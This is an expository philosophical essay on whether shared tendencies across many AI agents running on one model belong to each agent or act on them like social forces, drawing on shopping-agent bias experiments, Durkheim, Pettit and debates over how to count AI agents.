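# Shared dispositions in populations of AI agents: whose dispositions they are and who answers for them

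## What are shared dispositions in AI agents, and what is in dispute?

A shared disposition is a tendency, common to many AI agents, to behave in a certain way. An AI agent is a program that pursues a task with some independence, such as booking a trip or ordering a firm's printer paper. Companies run large numbers of these agents, many of them on the same model, the trained network that produces their words and decisions. Agents on the same model tend to make the same choices and mistakes, and to change together when the company behind the model releases a new version.

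Sociologists and philosophers have argued for more than a century over such patterns in human populations. Some explain a pattern by what each individual thinks and wants, while others hold that something at the level of the group influences the individuals. The same disagreement now arises over AI agents, and it matters in practice because somebody has to answer for the damage when a thousand agents go wrong in the same way.

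### From one model to a thousand agents

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. The developer, the company that trains the model, sets the weights in two broad stages. In pretraining, it adjusts them little by little so that the model gets better at predicting the next word in a vast body of text. Later training adjusts them again, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the weights are changed to make high-scoring answers more likely. When training ends, the weights are fixed and are in effect a file that is easy to copy. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that this lets a developer spread the huge cost of one training run over millions of instances.

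An instance is one running use of the model. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, suggest thinking of it as roughly a single chat session, with one user and one history. The server feeds the model the text of the session so far, the model computes probabilities for the next word, and the server draws a word, adds it to the text and repeats. Because of that draw, two instances with identical text can give different answers. Nothing that happens in one instance changes the weights, so one instance cannot affect another through them. Chan and colleagues describe instances as causally independent unless they interact or affect something they share, such as one user's bank account.

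*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes current AI agents as a model with added software for reasoning, memory and tool use. In practice, that software runs a loop. It sends the model the task and the record so far, carries out whatever action the model outputs, adds the result to the record and sends everything again. This record, called the conversation thread, ties successive runs into one exchange or task. The operator, the business that deploys the agents, can start a thousand such loops in an afternoon, each with its own thread and all using the same weights.

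"A thousand agents" may not be the right count. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers ties the user's conversation partner to the thread and rejects both the abstract model and the hardware as candidates.

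### What goes into an agent's behaviour

An episode at OpenAI shows how training, instructions and updates can each contribute to a shared disposition. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar in conversation. The company looked into its verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a personality setting called "Nerdy". The setting used a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's input, that called for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", which means they used the word at nearly eighty times the rate of other responses.

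The prompt was only part of the cause. In training, OpenAI had used a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. As creature words became more common in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI infers from this that the habit had transferred beyond the Nerdy prompt. If so, the habit was by then in the weights, where every instance would have it, and the prompt only made it more pronounced.

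OpenAI retired the setting in March 2026 and removed the reward. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it showed the same tendency to mention goblins, so the company added an instruction against this for Codex, its coding agent. Each of these steps was an update, a change to the weights or standing instructions that reaches many agents at once. Users did not have to do anything for the behaviour to change.

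Other agents are a further influence. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, write the next internal state of agent *i* as

hᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ( eᵢ(t+1), dᵢ(t+1) )

where *e* is what the agent observes of its surroundings, *d* is what reaches it from the other agents in the latest exchange, and *f* is its own way of turning the two into a new state. What reaches each agent depends in turn on the states of all the others.

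The formula helps separate two ways agents can come to behave alike. The first is common-cause likeness: agents that run on one model under one prompt have nearly the same *f*, so they will respond alike to similar surroundings even if they never exchange messages. The second is social influence: if *d* affects their behavior, agents can also grow alike because each responds to what the others say or do. Some real deployments have both. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic published a demonstration in April 2026 in which nine agents worked in parallel on a safety research problem and shared findings through a common forum. All nine ran on Claude, so a hunch they all had could have come from Claude's training or from the forum.

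### Dispositions, regularities and forces

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Some people sneeze when they step into bright sunlight, and they have that disposition even at midnight, when nothing triggers it. An AI agent's output involves a random draw, so a disposition makes a particular choice more likely in certain circumstances than it would otherwise be.

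An intentional disposition is one that makes sense given what the agent believes, wants or values, and that responds to reasons. For example, a shopper might always buy fair-trade coffee because she thinks the growers get more of the money. If she learns that they don't, she will probably stop. A disposition to sneeze is not intentional, because a person can't be reasoned out of it.

A shared regularity is a pattern of behaviour across many individuals, whatever its cause. For example, many people in a city wear coats on the first cold morning of autumn, without coordinating, because each of them feels the cold and makes the same sensible decision.

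A social force is a supposed population-level cause that moves individuals regardless of their own reasons. For example, newspapers write that panic "swept" the depositors of a failing bank. Taken literally, this means the panic would have sent a depositor to the counter even if she had no reason to go. A simpler explanation is that she saw people queuing, worked out that the cash would run short, and so had a good reason to join the queue. Some philosophers, including Philip Pettit, deny that social forces ever take over from people's own reasons.

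None of this vocabulary assumes that an AI agent is conscious. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a robot that crosses a room and does complicated things in it without having humanlike beliefs about the room. Chalmers says a system has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" if its behaviour can be interpreted in those terms, whether or not it has real beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, go further and ask whether language models have genuine beliefs, desires and intentions, but they look for the answer in the models' internal representations and dispositions to act. Arbel and colleagues argue pragmatically that if sanctions can change what an agent does, it is useful for the law to talk about the agent's goals, whether or not the agent is conscious.

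### An invented example: the first supplier on the list

In an invented case, forty firms each run twenty-five purchasing agents, all on the same model. The agents buy office supplies from a trade directory that shows every firm the same suppliers in the same order. For some months the agents choose suppliers by price and delivery time. Then all thousand agents start to favour whichever supplier is listed first, even when the fifth sells the same toner for less. The firms overpay and the other suppliers lose business.

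There are four versions of what happened.

- (a) A quirk of training. Somewhere in training, a reward gave a slight edge to early options. The lean was in the weights all along, and it came to light when the directory grew from three suppliers to thirty.
- (b) A prompt template. All forty firms bought the same ready-made system prompt from a consultant. It tells the agent to go down the list and stop at the first supplier that meets the requirements.
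- (c) An overnight update. The developer replaced the model's weights on Monday night. On Tuesday morning the agents favoured the first supplier, though no firm had touched anything.
- (d) Copying. The agents can read and post recommendations on a shared board. A few of them happened to do well with the first supplier and posted that, others followed and posted in their turn, and soon the board recommended little else.

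In (a), (b) and (c), the agents are alike because of a common cause. In (d), they are alike because of social influence, although a readiness to trust what other agents post might itself come from training.

Parts of this have been observed in the laboratory. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, shuffled the positions at random, and let agents running on three models from that year choose. Their estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical product directly below it. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 also strongly favored the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored the middle two. The prompt did not ask for any of these preferences, so they probably come from the weights,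 as in (a), though the experiment does not trace them to a step in training.

Version (c) has a fairly exact counterpart. During the work, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. In the runs that compared the two, the preview was slightly less likely to pick a product from the top row than from the bottom one, and its replacement was about 1.8 times as likely to do so. The most popular office lamp also changed, although the same eight lamps were on sale at the same prices.

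Even a small bias can matter in a large population of agents. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) reports that shopping agents, using models that are now rather old, chose the first-listed of two options in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. If a thousand unbiased agents chose between two equal suppliers, the first-listed supplier would nearly always get between 470 and 530 orders. If each agent instead had a 56.3% chance of choosing the first-listed supplier, that supplier could expect about 563 orders, and adding more agents would not average out the difference. The bias is also easy to miss. Buecheler and colleagues warn that if a tester lists each product first half of the time, an agent that always chooses the first option will seem to have no preference between the products.

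### The two readings

On one reading, each of the thousand agents has its own disposition to favour the first supplier, and the pattern across the forty firms is just the sum of these dispositions. Their common origin makes no difference, just as three sisters are each punctual even if their parents drilled the habit into all of them.

On the other reading, the lean is a force that acts on each agent. The agent's task is to buy well, and it can see the prices. But something from outside (the developer's training run, the consultant's template, the crowd on the board) tips the choice in a thousand places at once, whatever reasons the agent has. The pattern is then the thing to explain, and the single agents are only instances of it.

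The shopping experiments give some support to both views. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position and added that the customer was price sensitive, sensitivity to price rose steeply, nearly sixfold for GPT-4.1 on their scale. This looks like the coffee buyer, who adjusts when she learns something relevant. But telling the agents just to ignore position made no statistically significant difference to the position effects in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and only weakened the top-row effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which looks more like the sneeze. The comparison is loose, because an instruction isn't quite the same as a reason. A tendency that resists reasons might also still belong to the agent that has it, as many such tendencies do in people.

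The four versions may also need different answers. The quirk in (a) is in the weights, so it seems to be the agent's own. The crowd in (d) is closest to a force, and the template and the update are harder to place. Ferrarotti and colleagues compare this question to an old debate in psychology over whether the person or the situation determines behaviour, and they want a theory of how the two combine.

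The choice of reading affects blame, repair and liability. If the lean is each agent's own, the natural complaint is that a thousand agents chose badly and that forty firms put them to work without checking, and each firm answers for its own twenty-five. If it is a force, attention shifts to whoever started it, who could be the developer, the consultant, or the people who run the board. A firm that thinks the fault lies in its agents will correct or replace them, which achieves little in (d) if the new ones read the same board. A mistake about the source can also make the law less effective, since, as Arbel and colleagues argue, a sanction that falls on the wrong AI does not deter the one that did the harm. In (c), none of the forty firms did anything between Monday's good orders and Tuesday's bad ones, so a court would have to decide in what sense the bad orders were theirs.

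## Can a social regularity take over from an individual's own reasons?

The idea that a pattern in a population can act on the people in it took shape in the nineteenth century, when European governments began to publish figures on crime, marriage and suicide. The figures changed little from year to year, and some readers concluded that society moves people by forces they don't notice. Ian Hacking tells the history of this conclusion in *The Taming of Chance* (1990). Philip Pettit argues in *Three Issues in Social Ontology* (2014) that it was a mistake, though he agrees that facts about a society can explain what its members do.

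### The steady figures

In the 1820s the French ministry of justice began publishing annual crime statistics, and the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet noticed that the figures were similar from year to year. French courts tried 6,988 people for serious crimes in 1826, 6,929 in 1827, 7,396 in 1828 and 7,373 in 1829, and convicted 61 or 62 percent of them each year. Nobody had arranged this, and the accused were mostly strangers to one another. Quetelet concluded that society prepares the crimes and that the criminal is only the instrument.

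Henry Thomas Buckle brought the idea to a wide public in his *History of Civilization in England* (1857–61). He reported that about 240 people killed themselves in London every year. The number was 266 in 1846, the year of a railway panic, and 256, 247, 213 and 229 in the next four years. In a given state of society, Buckle wrote, "a certain number of persons must put an end to their own life". He thought that private circumstances determined which people did so, but that neither love of life nor fear of the next world could lower the total. If he was right, then love of life, which is a reason to go on living, had no effect on some Londoners each year because the total had to be reached.

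Tolstoy drew a similar lesson for history in the second epilogue to *War and Peace* (1869). He says the old way of writing history lost its foundations once someone showed that the number of births or crimes follows mathematical laws. He grants that people feel free, but they also feel that the earth stands still. Astronomy taught them to accept that it moves, and he asks them to accept, in the same way, a dependence they can't feel. Writers of the time called the problem statistical determinism, and Hacking (1983) describes "conceptual confusions, false starts, and crazy responses" in their debate.

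Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, based his method on social regularities. His first study of suicide was subtitled "a study of moral statistics", as *The Taming of Chance* records, and his first book, five years later, promised to practise a science of morality. In *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895), he defined a social fact as any way of acting that can exert an external constraint on the individual, or, in his second wording, one that is general throughout a society and exists independently of its individual manifestations. Nobody forces a Frenchman to speak French or pay in francs, but he can't get by otherwise. An industrialist may use the previous century's methods, but he will go bankrupt. People hardly feel the constraint of a social fact while they go along with it, but they discover it when they try to resist.

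In *Suicide* (1897), Durkheim argued that collective tendencies are forces as real as physical ones. A society's members change from year to year, yet its suicide rate stays the same as long as the society does, so he reasoned that the cause can't lie in the particular people. He also considered motives. French officials recorded a presumed motive for each suicide, such as poverty or family trouble. Between 1856 and 1878, suicides in France rose by about 40%, but each motive's share of the total stayed much the same. Durkheim thought it too great a coincidence that every kind of private trouble had grown at the same pace, and concluded that the motives were only apparent causes.

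A more mundane explanation is that officials kept guessing in the same proportions. Durkheim knew of this weakness and described the tables as a record of what officials, often junior ones, believed. Even the totals depend on judgement, since, as *Ian Hacking on chance as worldview* (2013) points out, the decision to classify a death as suicide is partly social. Hacking mentions a worse case, the 1840 United States census, which made it appear that the North was full of insane black people while those in the South were sane and healthy. This suited the defenders of slavery.

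### Overriding and outflanking

Even if the figures were sound, they might show either of two different things about the people they describe, and Pettit has a word for each.

Social laws *override* psychological laws if the two are inconsistent. A person then acts as the social law predicts, even though his beliefs and desires would lead him to do something else. Social laws *outflank* psychological laws if the two are consistent but nobody could derive the social laws from the psychological ones. Everyone then behaves as psychology predicts, and the social law holds for some further reason.

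Buckle claims that the regularity in suicides overrides individuals' own reasons, which has a strange consequence. If only 190 Londoners had killed themselves by the middle of December and the year's total had to reach about 240, some fifty people with no more reason to die than their neighbours would have to kill themselves by the end of the year.

Outflanking is less dramatic. Durkheim's industrialist may be an example of it. Old-fashioned factories go bankrupt, so the factories that remain use modern methods, whatever their owners think of progress. No owner acts against his own psychology, and a study of the owners' minds alone would not explain the pattern. (An individualist could answer that the bankruptcies come from customers who prefer cheaper goods, so psychology explains the pattern after all once we include the customers. Whether there are any real cases of outflanking is therefore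 open to dispute.)

Pettit reserves the term "anti-individualism" proper for the overriding view. His own individualism is only the denial of that view, and doesn't imply that people could think and plan in isolation. As *Atomism versus holism in social ontology* (2023) explains, Pettit and his co-author Frank Jackson hold that whether people's minds depend on other people is a separate question from individualism, although many writers confuse the two. In *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science*, Pettit (2000) largely agrees with Peter Winch that people need one another to follow rules at all. But he disputes Winch's conclusion that sociologists therefore can't explain social patterns by the attitudes and relations of individuals. He also allows that an organised group can itself be an agent, which is another question separate from individualism.

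### Three arguments against overriding

Pettit's first argument appeals to parsimony, and he compares social forces with the vital force that some biologists once believed in. Vitalists thought that chemistry could not explain living things and that something extra must animate them. As biochemistry improved, biologists had less and less need for the extra force, and they gave it up. An overriding social force would be a similar addition. It would have to make a person act differently from how their beliefs and desires were about to make them act, and nobody has described how it could do that.

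The comparison is apt because Durkheim had used living things to make the opposite point. In the preface to the second edition of the *Rules*, he observes that a living cell contains only lifeless particles, and that bronze is harder than the copper and tin in it. He thought that a society could likewise have properties that no member has. But copper atoms in bronze obey the same laws as copper atoms elsewhere. The analogy therefore supports the idea that a whole can have new properties, and perhaps outflanking, but it doesn't support overriding.

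Pettit next argues that no data require such a force. Simple probability, which most of Buckle's readers did not know, supports him. If *n* people each have a small, independent chance *p* of doing something in a given year, the expected total is *np*, and the typical deviation from it is about √(*np*). London suicides averaged 242 a year over Buckle's five years, so the typical deviation should be about 16. The actual deviation was about 21. The figures that impressed Buckle are therefore slightly less steady than one would expect from a large number of people who never influence one another and obey no common law.

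A force that held the total to a quota would raise it in low years and lower it in high ones, so the totals would vary less than they would by chance. The German economist Wilhelm Lexis developed a test along these lines in the 1870s, and almost every series he tried varied more than chance would predict. In Quetelet's crime figures, for example, about 7,200 people stood trial each year. Chance alone would give a typical deviation of 85, but the actual deviation was about 250. Extra variation of this kind suggests that something changed from year to year for many people at once, such as the price of bread or the zeal of the police. People can respond to such shared circumstances for good reasons of their own.

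His remaining argument is about how we deal with each other. We ask people why they did something, give them evidence, object to their plans, and expect them to change their minds if the objection is good. This works well enough that we rely on it in friendships and business. If social laws regularly overrode people's reasons, we should expect it to break down far more often than it does.

Tolstoy would reply that we would feel we act on reasons even if we didn't, just as we feel that the earth is still. But astronomers had measurements that a stationary earth could not explain, and the crime tables contain no comparable evidence against our acting on reasons. Norms are a better challenge, because people often follow them without thinking of their own advantage. In *The cultural and the agentic*, Daniel Nettle (2017) describes his local bakery, where the price of a loaf stays the same however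 few loaves are left and whoever is buying. Customers would be outraged if it didn't. According to some theories of cultural evolution, people adopt the norms around them so credulously that whole societies have died out because of bad ones.

Nettle thinks this account leaves out much of how people treat norms. People do keep to norms when nobody would catch them breaking one, but they also protest, cheat and campaign, and they abandon norms that no longer suit them. These changes tend to follow people's interests, which is hard to explain if socialisation fully determines people's motives.

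He also recalls a scene from *War and Peace* in which Polish cavalrymen drown while swimming across a river in front of Napoleon, although there is a ford nearby. Their colonel has begged for permission to swim across because he wants the Emperor to see what his men will do for him. The motive is foolish, and Napoleon barely looks up, but anyone can understand it. The scene need not be explained by a social force overriding the will to live.

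### How unemployment can explain crime

Pettit holds that social facts can explain things even if nothing social overrides anybody's psychology. The most useful part of his position is his account of why, which he and Jackson call program explanation. A computer program ensures that some electrical process or other will produce the right result, but the program doesn't produce the result itself.

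His example is a rise in unemployment that leads to a rise in crime. Suppose a factory closes in a town and thefts go up over the following year. One former worker steals food because he has run out of money. Another has free time and joins a friend who sells stolen bicycles. A third used to worry that a conviction would cost him his job, and he no longer has a job to lose. What each thief wanted, believed and had the chance to do fully explains his theft, so the rise in unemployment isn't needed to complete any of these explanations.

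Unemployment nevertheless explains something the separate stories leave out. With so many people short of money and with less to lose, it was very likely that some of them would have a motive and an opportunity to steal. If the first man had found work in the next town, somebody else would probably have been in his position. The higher-level fact ensures, or nearly ensures, that some individual motive will produce the result, but it adds no force of its own to the motives.

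A list of the thieves and their motives would show what happened. The fact about unemployment also shows that much the same would have happened with different thieves. A mayor who wants fewer thefts next year needs to know this, because the thefts will probably continue if one of the thieves moves away but the jobs don't come back.

The word "ensures" is justified only for a large population. In a village with three unemployed people, there may well be no theft by any of them. The link between unemployment and crime can also fail on a large scale. Recorded crime in the United States fell during the recession that began in 2007, although unemployment roughly doubled. This is less of a problem for a program explanation than for a social law that moved people regardless of their reasons, because unemployment raises crime only where it gives enough people a motive and an opportunity, and benefits,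 policing or family support can prevent that.

Some philosophers object that the account gives social facts too small a role. If the motives alone cause the crimes, they argue, then unemployment is at best a sign that the motives are present, and calling it an explanation overstates its role. Pettit replies that a fact can be causally relevant without itself producing the effect. How serious the objection seems probably depends on whether one thinks causes must themselves produce their effects.

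### A disposition that nearly everyone has inherited

So far the motives have differed from one person to the next. Pettit himself considers a harder case for his view, in which nearly everybody has the same disposition and got it from a process that worked on groups. Suppose that in the distant past, groups whose members united against outsiders survived and the others died out. Nearly everyone alive today would then have inherited a disposition to unite with their own group against outsiders. Biologists call this process group selection and disagree about how much of it there has been, but the example is only hypothetical.

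The disposition to close ranks when strangers threaten has many features of a social force. Its cause lies at the level of groups, nobody chose it, and it may lead a person to take risks that do her no good. It would also produce a striking regularity, since people in every country would respond to such threats in the same way.

Pettit still counts the disposition as psychologically intelligible. Group selection would explain how people came to have it, but the disposition itself makes sense in a creature with attachments and fears. People care about their own side, see the outsiders as a danger, and act accordingly. Selection works by giving individuals a certain psychology, and it doesn't afterwards correct what that psychology leads them to do. Individuals' own psychology therefore sustains the social regularity, and nothing has overridden that psychology.

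Suppose a villager who bars the gate against strangers learns that they are refugees from a flood. If she opens the gate, her disposition has responded to a reason in the ordinary way. If she keeps it shut, she may distrust the story or be more frightened than she should be, and both are familiar human failings. A social regularity would override her own reasons only if she trusted the strangers, wanted them inside, saw nothing against it, and still barred the gate. Even then, we would probably suspect that she had a compulsion before we suspected a law of society.

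Pettit says the argument is not decisive, and he is right to be cautious. It relies on psychological intelligibility, which can be stretched too far. If every tendency that a person experiences as a feeling or an urge counts as part of her psychology, no evidence could reveal an overriding force, and denying that such forces exist becomes empty. To give the denial substance, Pettit has to require that the tendency fit with the rest of what she believes and wants, and that it give way at least sometimes when those change. Whether a tendency meets these requirements is a factual question, and the answer could differ between human loyalty and other dispositions, including one that a machine acquired in training.

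### Lisa, Larry and the limits on a choice

The philosopher Sally Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, argues that a social structure can explain what people do by limiting what they are able to do. She thinks individualists look for social causes in the wrong place when they ask how a structure could move a person except through that person's mind.

She borrows an example from Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give a class of fifty one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A because her final paper was the best and only one A was available. The fact that her paper was thoughtful and original isn't enough to explain the grade, since several other students may have written papers like that too. Her grade depended on everyone else's, so facts about Mary alone can't explain it.

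Haslanger's social case concerns a couple, Lisa and Larry, who are equally talented and experienced and have no prejudices about who should do what at home. They have a baby and can't afford decent childcare. Women in their community earn on average 75% of what men earn, so it makes sense for Larry to keep his job and for Lisa to give up hers. She wants what is best for the family and correctly believes that this is best. But other couples reason in the same way, so employers come to see women as a poorer risk and offer them worse jobs, which maintains the wage gap for the next couple.

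Lisa's reasons explain why she quit, given her options, but not why she had those options or why so many women with quite different personalities make the same choice. To explain that, we have to look at the position she occupies. Haslanger insists that Lisa's choice can still be rational and autonomous. As an individual, Lisa could have walked out on Larry and the baby, but as a wife and mother in that arrangement she had no other real option.

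Haslanger uses Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes to show how both explanations can be true. Clyde stands up when the Queen enters. Her entrance is the triggering cause, which explains why he stands up at that moment. The structuring cause is that he is her subject and etiquette requires him to stand, which explains why her entrance makes him stand rather than clap or take off his hat. The distinction also fits Pettit's inherited disposition. Group selection would explain why the arrival of strangers makes villagers close ranks, and the arrival explains why they do it today.

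It is unclear how far Haslanger departs from Pettit. She calls his account of program explanation inadequate but doesn't argue the point, and the position of working mothers does seem to ensure that some reason or other will lead many of them to quit. Lauren Ross (2023), in *What is social structural explanation?*, builds on Haslanger and treats structure as a causal constraint, a special kind of cause that limits outcomes. On that reading, Haslanger adds to program explanation an account of how the higher-level fact affects outcomes in one important class of cases. The survey *Social structural explanation* separates structural explanations that are autonomous from psychology from those that are not. The explanation in Lisa's case could be put in either group, because it abstracts from her personality but would fail if she didn't care about the baby.

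Haslanger does differ from Jackson and Pettit on one point. She holds that people absorb shared ways of seeing things, or "schemas", which affect perception and attention as well as beliefs and desires, and she objects that Jackson and Pettit leave such processes out of their psychology without giving a reason. Imagine that it never occurs to Lisa or Larry that he could be the one to stay at home. Nothing has overridden Lisa's reasons, but she has never applied them to that option. Pettit can say that she would consider it if a friend brought it up, and often she would. But when people can't take an option seriously even after someone has pointed it out, it becomes harder to distinguish a limit on their reasons from a defeat of those reasons.

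### When it doesn't matter who the individuals are

In *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science* (2013), Christian List and Kai Spiekermann try to settle when an explanation should refer to individuals and when it should stay at the social level. They accept that political phenomena result from individuals' attitudes and behaviour, but argue that a social-level explanation is required when a social regularity is robust, meaning that it would survive changes in the individual facts underlying it.

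The reasoning draws on an account of causes as difference-makers, which List had worked out with Peter Menzies. On this account, *C* makes the difference to *E* when *E* occurs if *C* occurs, and *E* would not have occurred if *C* had not. Let *U* be high unemployment in the factory town, *E* the rise in thefts, and *R* the exact set of people and motives through which unemployment led to theft that year. At least in the simple version of the story, *U* meets both conditions, so it is the difference-maker. *R* meets only the first, because if those exact people and motives had been absent while unemployment stayed high, a slightly different set would have taken their place and thefts would still have risen.

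The same test can favour individuals. If one family commits most of the burglaries in a village, and the burglaries would stop if the family left, then the family makes the difference and the village's criminal climate does not explain them. List and Spiekermann therefore treat the choice between individual and social explanations as an empirical question, and they apply the test to ethnic conflict, social networks and international relations. They treat the social fact as a cause in its own right, whereas Pettit says only that it programs for the result. But they do not claim that it can make people act against their own reasons. A regularity can be robust because many different people would find a reason to act in the same way.

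### What each would concede to Durkheim

Haslanger could accept most of his first criterion. She also thinks that social constraints are external, since nobody can remove them just by thinking or intending otherwise, and his industrialist is in much the same position as Lisa. But she would reject the inference that people who are constrained are therefore compelled.

List and Spiekermann would accept at least the form of the argument from turnover. If the suicide rate stays the same while the people change, that is a reason to explain it at the level of the society. But they would not accept that the social fact exists apart from individuals, since on their view it results from what individuals think and do.

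Durkheim also held that the cause of a social fact must lie in earlier social facts and not in individual minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* helps show how strong this claim is by distinguishing the thesis that social-level explanations are indispensable from the thesis that they sometimes need no foundation in facts about individuals. Pettit can accept much of the first thesis, because a program explanation gives information that no list of motives contains. The second is harder for him to accept, because on his account some motives must have been at work, even though a sociologist may not need to know which.

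Durkheim's position is partly compatible with Pettit's. In a footnote to *Suicide*, he says that the collective force requires a definite number of acts, but not that any particular person perform them, so some people may resist it while it overcomes others. Pettit could agree that a social fact can raise a total without settling who contributes to it, as unemployment can raise the number of thefts without settling who steals. But he would have to reject the claim that the force requires a definite number, because if enough people resisted, it could reach that number only by overcoming others who had no reason of their own to give way.

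## How many agents are there when one model runs many times?

Quetelet could rely on the French courts' totals when arguing about social forces, because each defendant had one body and counted as one person. How to count AI agents is disputed. If the thousand purchasing agents that favour the first supplier are really one agent placing a thousand orders, there is no population for a social force to act on, and the pattern is no more social than one shopper's habit of buying the same brand.

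Biology has similar cases, such as Pando, an aspen clone in Utah with some 47,000 genetically identical trunks on one root system. A forester has reason to count thousands of trees, because felling one trunk leaves the rest standing, but a geneticist has reason to count one organism.

Philosophers call the question of how to count AI minds the individuation problem. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) split it in two. They ask whether the conversations now running on one model in different data centres belong to one mind or many, and whether one mind lasts through a whole conversation. Both questions remain even if AI minds are only a useful fiction, because we still have to decide which outputs to ascribe to the same fictional mind. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six places where recent work has drawn the boundary of an AI self: the weights, the instance, the collective,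 the lineage, the character, and the model plus its surrounding software.

### The model and the machine

If the model is the agent, all its running copies are one agent because they share the same weights. Copying the file adds no agent, just as a second printing of *Emma* adds no novel, and the agent doesn't end when the operator stops every running copy. Retraining produces new weights, which compute a different function. On a strict reading, the overnight update in version (c) of the supplier story therefore replaced one agent with another, though somebody who counts by lineage could say that one agent had changed. Engineers can also merge two models by averaging their weights, which would produce a third agent.

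Most philosophers who have written on the problem reject the view that there is just one agent, the model itself. Beckmann and Butlin set out three objections from Chalmers. A model is an abstract function and would exist even if nobody ran it. It doesn't change during a conversation, but whatever the user is talking to apparently does. And copies of one model behave so differently in different settings that no single set of beliefs and desires fits them all.

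The last complaint is weaker in the case of the purchasing agents, which have the same prompt and the same kind of task, and do behave alike. But even they have different information. One agent's record includes the fact that the office printer takes only one make of toner, and another's does not. That fact is not in the weights, so it is hard to see how a belief about the printer could be the model's.

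One option is to count each machine that runs the model as an agent, since a machine is a concrete thing with a location. On this view, installing the model on a second server creates a second agent, and switching a server off pauses one. But a server in New York may handle the first step of a conversation, one in Texas the second and one in California the third, while a single processor works on many conversations at once. If each machine is an agent, a single toner order could have three buyers, each also buying for rival firms. Moving a conversation to another machine would hand it to a different agent, and moving two conversations onto one processor would merge their agents. The philosopher Jonathan Birch still gives the view some support. He argues that if anything about a language model is conscious, the only plausible candidates are a physical implementation or a single forward pass,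 the computation that produces the next word.

### Threads, quasi-beliefs and a shopping cart

Chalmers asks what a user is talking to. As Beckmann and Butlin report, he looks for a single system that really processes her messages and produces the replies, lasts through the conversation, and has the beliefs and desires it appears to have, which must also be coherent. His answer is a virtual entity tied to the conversation's thread of memory.

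Something "virtual" in this sense is still real. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a forum post on the same question, recounts his comparison with the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Many computers implement the cart, and no single computer is the cart. A shopper can still put a kettle in it, find the kettle there the next day and take it out.

A thread is a series of model instances, each considered only while it processes one step of a conversation. Each instance after the first is the *successor* of the one before, meaning that it receives the earlier instance's conversational history, including the latest input and output, as its own context. The hardware and the model can change within a thread.

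An operator can therefore pause an agent without harm. If she saves the record on Friday and resumes it a year later, the agent has no sign of the gap apart from any dates in the record. But if she duplicates a record halfway through a task and continues both versions, there are two series with a common first half. If she pastes two records together and gives the result to one instance, the two series have a common second half. One could say that two agents overlap, or that an agent has split or fused. The definition doesn't settle which description is right.

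Chalmers also draws a parallel with the television series *Severance*, in which employees undergo a procedure that separates their memories of work from their memories of home. Each employee has one brain and two streams of memory. Chalmers is inclined to think that memory matters more than the body for personal identity, and on that view each employee is two people. By the same reasoning, one set of weights with a thousand separate records gives a thousand agents.

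Those agents have minds only in the thin sense that they have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Chalmers adapts these notions from interpretivism, the view that to believe something is just to behave in a way that others can suitably interpret as believing it. He admits that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cover it.

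Benjamin Congdon, who reviewed the paper on his website, is bothered by how easily a system can be credited with quasi-desires. ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user, and he thinks it could replace GPT-5 in much of the paper without affecting the arguments about threads. He is probably right, but this matters little for counting agents, since one can count the pieces on a chessboard without knowing what they are made of. It matters more for deciding whether a preference for the first supplier is an intentional disposition. The agent's orders fit either a quasi-desire for good value, pursued badly, or a quasi-desire for whatever is listed first, and interpretation alone may not decide between the two.

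Congdon also objects that quasi-beliefs are unstable. They reverse as soon as a user tells the model to play a villain, which looks to him more like a prediction about a text than a psychological state. He prefers to describe such a system as a simulator, which produces the most plausible continuation in the circumstances. One can reply that an actor's convictions don't change when he plays Iago, and that a quasi-desire to follow the user's instructions would explain both the helpful assistant and the villain. The strength of this reply depends on how much stays constant when the model switches roles.

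He also objects that a thread could alternate between two models word by word, with GPT-4o supplying one word and Claude 3 Sonnet the next. He hasn't tried it, but he expects the text to be coherent, and he concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single words. The definition can accommodate this case, because each model receives the full history and so counts as the other's successor. But the example shows how little a thread contributes to an agent's dispositions. A buyer run this way would have one memory but two trainings, and if only one of the models favoured the first supplier, we could not tell from the thread whether the buyer did.

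### What passes from one word to the next

Birch argues that even within one chatbot conversation, the lasting companion is an illusion, because only the transcript connects one step with the next. He compares the chatbot to a British medical practice where the patient sees a different doctor each time. Even if each doctor left a full transcript for the next, nobody would accept that the patient had the same doctor at every visit.

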